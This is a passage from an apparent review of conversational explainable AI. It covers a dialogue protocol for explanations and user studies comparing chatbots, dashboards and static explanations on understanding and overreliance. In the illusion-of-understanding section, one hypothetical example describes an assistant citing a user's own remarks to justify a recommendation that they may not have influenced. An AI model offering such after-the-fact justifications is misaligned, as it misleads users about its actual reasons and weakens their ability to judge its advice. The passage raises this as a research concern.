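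This design fills several gaps in the Melbourne protocol. A "why not" request must name the foil, so the system does not have to guess it. The system has replies for cases where it cannot explain. It also keeps a record of the explanations it has given and of those the user has asked it to replace, which partly serves as a commitment store. The dialogue ends only when the user accepts or rejects the claim, so the system cannot end it with a counter-argument.

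It is stricter in other ways. The two sides take turns making one move each. Users can object to an explanation only by asking for a different one, not by giving a counter-argument, and they cannot go back to an explanation once they have moved on. One participant in the designers' trial reported getting stuck on a "why not" answer and wanted a way to return to earlier points. The system cannot ask the user anything, which the designers want to change.

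Stepin and colleagues treated conformity to the protocol more carefully than the Melbourne group did. Every move in their trial followed the protocol ("no deviation from the protocol can be observed"), so they looked for other evidence. They counted which requests participants used and asked what was missing. Participants wanted, among other things, the probability of a prediction and the second most likely answer. This is a better test of a protocol because it can reveal moves the designers left out.

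### Does anyone still use the protocol?

Later papers have sometimes credited the protocol with more than it does. None of its components records what the explainee understands, yet *Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022), a blueprint for agents that explain language software, cited it as a way to estimate how well users understand a model. The formal rules also don't require the explainee and then the explainer to acknowledge an explanation, although the transcripts contain such exchanges. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) describes the protocol as confirming understanding through this double acknowledgement.

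Shaheen and colleagues analyzed what medical experts need when they must agree on a recommendation, then built their own dialogue game for them. The game has separate requests for when an expert accepts a statement but does not see why it is true, doubts it, or does not know what a term means. The Melbourne protocol can record doubt as an argument, but it uses return_question for the other two cases.

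No conversational system from 2025 or 2026 appears to use the Melbourne protocol. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) presents a system that lets people talk freely about a static explanation, and cites Miller for the view that explanation is interactive. Designers may have less use for a fixed list of moves now that language models can respond to almost any wording, but a fluent model may still contradict itself or miss the foil. According to *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026), explanation is still something systems show to users, even though the systems now converse.

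## Do people understand an AI system better through dialogue?

Since 2018, researchers have compared people who could interact with an AI system's explanations to people who received more fixed ones. These experiments test Miller's general claim that interaction works better than one-shot explanation, but not the Melbourne protocol, because none of the systems followed its rules.

Some researchers measure understanding by asking people to predict what the system will do, name the inputs that influenced it or find its errors. Others ask people how well they think they understand it. A related measure is overreliance, which means following an AI system's incorrect advice.

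### Early results from 2018 and 2024

Vered, Miller and colleagues ran an early experiment that compared letting people choose which information to see with giving it in a set sequence, without any conversation. They described it in a 2018 paper for *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, a workshop at the Australian conference OZCHI. In the experiment, 36 students planned surveillance missions with unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended two plans, and the student picked one or rejected both. In one version, students could open whatever information they wanted about what the agent had perceived, inferred and predicted. In the other, they had to go through this information in a fixed order.

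Students who chose for themselves responded about 15% faster (p = 0.04, meaning a gap this large would arise only 4% of the time if the versions were equal). This is unsurprising, since they could skip information. They also trusted the agent more (p = 0.01). Their performance score was 55%, against 51% for the fixed order. Chance could easily produce that gap (p = 0.31), though the paper at one point calls it an improvement. The study did not test whether students understood the agent.

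Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested users' understanding in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. Participants learned about a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The interactive group picked questions from a menu, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one changed, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The static group received a report containing all the answers. Afterwards, both groups predicted the model's output without help for people they had seen before the lesson.

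The interactive group predicted the model's behaviour significantly better than the static group (p = 0.004), but did not feel that they understood it better. Both groups had the same information, so the advantage must have come from choosing it or from receiving it in small pieces. Mindlin and colleagues suggest that people think harder when they have to decide what to ask. The participants who improved most also asked more questions, especially about single attributes, but this may be because keen participants both asked more and learned more.

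The main weakness is that the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or did not finish, and those excluded from one format may have differed from those excluded from the other. The remaining groups were at least similar in size and had similar scores before the lesson.

### Loan decisions with and without a chatbot

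In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people acted as lenders and judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw a model's advice and could change their answer. The model was right about seven of the ten applicants.

One group saw only the advice. A second could also open five kinds of explanation from dashboard tabs. A third got the same explanations from a chatbot by choosing questions from buttons and menus. A fourth used a version of this chatbot that steered them towards the three features they had named as most important. The last group typed freely to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which ran the same explanation tools and put the results into words.

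| Group | Final answers correct | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Steering chatbot | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| Language-model chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

The two middle columns cover only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. A low figure for keeping one's own answer indicates overreliance. All four kinds of explanation significantly increased overreliance compared with advice alone, and the language-model chatbot increased it significantly more than the dashboard did. The menu chatbot and the dashboard did not differ significantly.

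Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, because losses from following bad advice offset the gains from following good advice. Every group scored below the model's 70% accuracy, so participants would have done better by always accepting its answer. Participants who overrelied on the model failed to tell good advice from bad, which the explanations were supposed to help them do.

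The abstract of He and colleagues' paper credits the conversational interface with better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the tests do not support this. Participants reported how well they understood the system, and the researchers compared the features participants named as important with the model's own ranking. Neither measure showed an advantage for the menu chatbots over the dashboard. On the ranking measure, the language-model group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations.

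Trust followed a similar pattern. Users of the dashboard and the menu chatbots found the system more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the advice, but no chatbot scored higher than the dashboard. The language-model group tended to trust the system slightly less than the other groups with explanations. They still gave up more of their correct answers, and they knew less about why the model had disagreed with them.

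The result for the language model is less certain than the other results. The researchers recruited that group later, in a follow-up that was not in their registered plan, and each participant saw only three wrong recommendations. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model might explain the same results more accurately or more persuasively.

### Chat compared with rereading and with written answers

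Free conversation had much better results in *Conversational Explanations*, where 60 people without a background in AI tried to understand explanations of image classifiers. These explanations highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the classifier's answer. One group discussed an explanation with a chatbot that the researchers had trained for the purpose. Another used the standard model they had built it from, and a control group reread the written material for 15 minutes.

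Before and after using a chatbot or rereading the explanations, participants saw how three classifiers had identified the same images. All three had given the same answers, so participants had to use the explanations to judge which would be most accurate on new images. Averaged across four explanation methods, the share of correct choices rose from 46% to 67% with the trained chatbot, from 46% to 54% with the standard one, and from 45% to 47% with rereading. Users of the trained chatbot also reported larger gains in understanding and trust.

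Rereading is a weak alternative to dialogue, however, because it gives people nothing new. Of the 358 questions that participants asked the two chatbots, 87 were about basics such as what a deep learning model is, so a short glossary might have helped the control group too. The difference between the chatbots is more informative, since both allowed the same kind of conversation. Three annotators checked a sample of answers and rated about 83% of the trained chatbot's as factually correct, against about 72% of the standard one's. The content of a chatbot's answers evidently matters, as well as the chance to ask questions.

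Each combination of group and explanation method had only five people, so the figures for individual methods are unreliable. The researchers also picked images for which the better classifiers gave more sensible explanations, so trusting the explanations was a good strategy. The study therefore could not detect overreliance on misleading explanations.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, compared a language-model assistant with written questions and answers. Their 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately flawed model. Everyone saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's predictions. Half could also ask the assistant about the charts, while the others received a list of questions and answers, based partly on what people had asked in earlier trials. Participants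 then made new predictions without this help and answered questions about the model.

The two groups performed almost equally:

- On questions about how the model worked, the chat group got 50% right and the written group 47%.
- When asked where the model made large errors, they got 34% and 31% right.
- Their predictions missed the true number of rentals by an average of 101 and 98 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model alone.

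None of these differences was significant. With about 21 people per group, the study was likely to detect an effect only if it was large, roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more. Kruschel and colleagues argue that a much larger sample would probably not change the result because the observed effect was so small, but an estimate from 42 people is too imprecise to support that. They call the results preliminary and plan a full study.

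### Telling people what an explanation cannot show

An accurate explanation can still mislead someone who reads too much into it. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. One explanation was a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score. The chart did not show what would happen if those factors changed, but several interviewees took it as advice, and one concluded that the applicant should increase every factor that had counted against him.

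The interviewees then got a dashboard with other explanations, and later a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. They often kept their misreadings even after using both. Some thought a second explanation confirmed what they already believed. The chatbot gave them correct information, but it never told them why the first explanation could not support their conclusion.

The researchers built the Explanation Navigator to supply that missing step. When the explanation on screen cannot answer a user's question, the chatbot says so, gives the reason and shows one that can. They tested it on 316 people, using either the chart or a set of curves showing how the score would change as each factor varied. Some saw only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed, some used a chatbot that stated its limits, and some used the full Navigator.

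Everyone then took a test, without the chatbot, on new applicants. The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
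| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These gains are large, and they lasted after the chatbot was gone. But the test covered much the same material as the chatbot had taught. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, and the explanation could not answer 77.5% of their questions. They were therefore told repeatedly that it had limits, while the comparison group was not. Xuan and colleagues also did not include a group that read the same warnings as plain text, or test an ordinary chatbot in the main experiment. Their study shows that guided conversation can teach people the limits of an explanation, but clear written warnings might do so too.

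### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared dialogue with. Mindlin and colleagues' static group received everything at once, and the control group in *Conversational Explanations* received nothing new. Dialogue did better in both studies, but it did no better than He and colleagues' dashboard or Kruschel and colleagues' written answers, which let people look up what they wanted. Miller counts clicking and dragging on a screen as interaction, so the dashboard was interactive by his definition. On that reading, the null results do not contradict his case against one-shot explanation, but they cast doubt on the further idea that conversation is better than other ways of choosing information.

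A menu shows people what they can ask, which helps those who don't know what information they lack. Free text allows questions that no designer thought of, but people have to come up with them. In He and colleagues' study, users based about 40% of their messages to the language model on questions the interface suggested. In other messages, they asked whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, which may encourage them to leave the decision to the model. Previous experience with chatbots may also matter. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) studied 34 people using a chatbot about heart-disease risk and found that those who had used chatbots before made better use of its explanations.

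Dialogue also helps only if people use it. Kruschel and colleagues report modest use of their assistant and suspect that the task was too easy, or the charts too clear, to prompt many questions. Xuan and colleagues required participants to ask questions, and Mindlin and colleagues made participants guess the model's answer before seeing any explanation. Results from these two studies may not apply to people who are free to stop using the system.

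### How fluent answers can create an illusion of understanding

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, a bias that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaole He and colleagues think it explains the overreliance in their study. A fluent answer addresses the user's question in ordinary sentences and leaves no obvious gap, so the user follows it easily, mistakes this for understanding the model and stops checking.

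Their correlations fit this account. Participants who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding tended to agree with the AI more (a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but were barely more accurate (0.05). They were also less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong (−0.29). But correlations cannot show that the feeling caused the reliance, and people who trust technology may score high on both. The researchers did not measure the illusion directly, which would require comparing each person's confidence with a test of what they knew.

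Participants who knew more about the model, as measured by the match between their list of important features and the model's ranking, were more accurate (0.33) but also gave up more correct answers (−0.30). People score higher on this measure by adopting the model's priorities, which are a poor guide when the model is wrong.

Conversation gives a system another way to seem convincing, because the system can use what the person has said. *Explanations as Dialogues*, a position paper, gives the hypothetical example of a traveller who tells an assistant that he has a child with him and likes the outdoors. When he asks why it recommends a destination, the assistant cites both remarks. He cannot tell whether they influenced the recommendation or the assistant added them afterwards to justify it. The example illustrates a risk of tailoring explanations to the listener, which Miller recommends.

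People can also understand more without feeling that they do, as Mindlin and colleagues' interactive group did. Similarly, users of the Navigator scored much higher without finding the explanations significantly easier. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might have rejected both systems.

### Evaluative AI

In 2023 Miller proposed a different response to overreliance, which he called evaluative AI. Most decision-support systems recommend an answer and then explain it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) argues that this takes control away from people, who may then distrust the system or rely on it too much. In Miller's proposal, the person suggests a hypothesis and the system offers evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. The 2024 paper applies the idea to images of skin lesions, so a user can examine the evidence on each possible diagnosis.

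The tool uses weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, this is usually the logarithm of P(e | h) / P(e | not h). The ratio compares how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if false. Suppose that 60% of melanomas have an irregular border but only 20% of other lesions do. The ratio is 3, so an irregular border has a positive weight and supports melanoma. A feature that is more common in other lesions has a negative weight and counts against melanoma.

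Tests of the proposal have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that it led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than either recommendations or explanations alone. Compared with recommendations, it also slightly increased under-reliance, where people don't use the AI when it is right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants engaged little with the evidence on both sides and seemed to think much as people do with conventional systems.

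The steering chatbot that He and colleagues based on Miller's idea of evaluative AI did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with the ordinary menu chatbot. But this was a weak test of the idea, because participants still saw the AI's recommendation, which evaluative AI is designed to leave out.

The proposal suits people who are making a decision, such as a loan officer who suspects that an applicant cannot repay and wants to check. It is less useful to an applicant who has been refused, although a list of the evidence in her favour could help her appeal.
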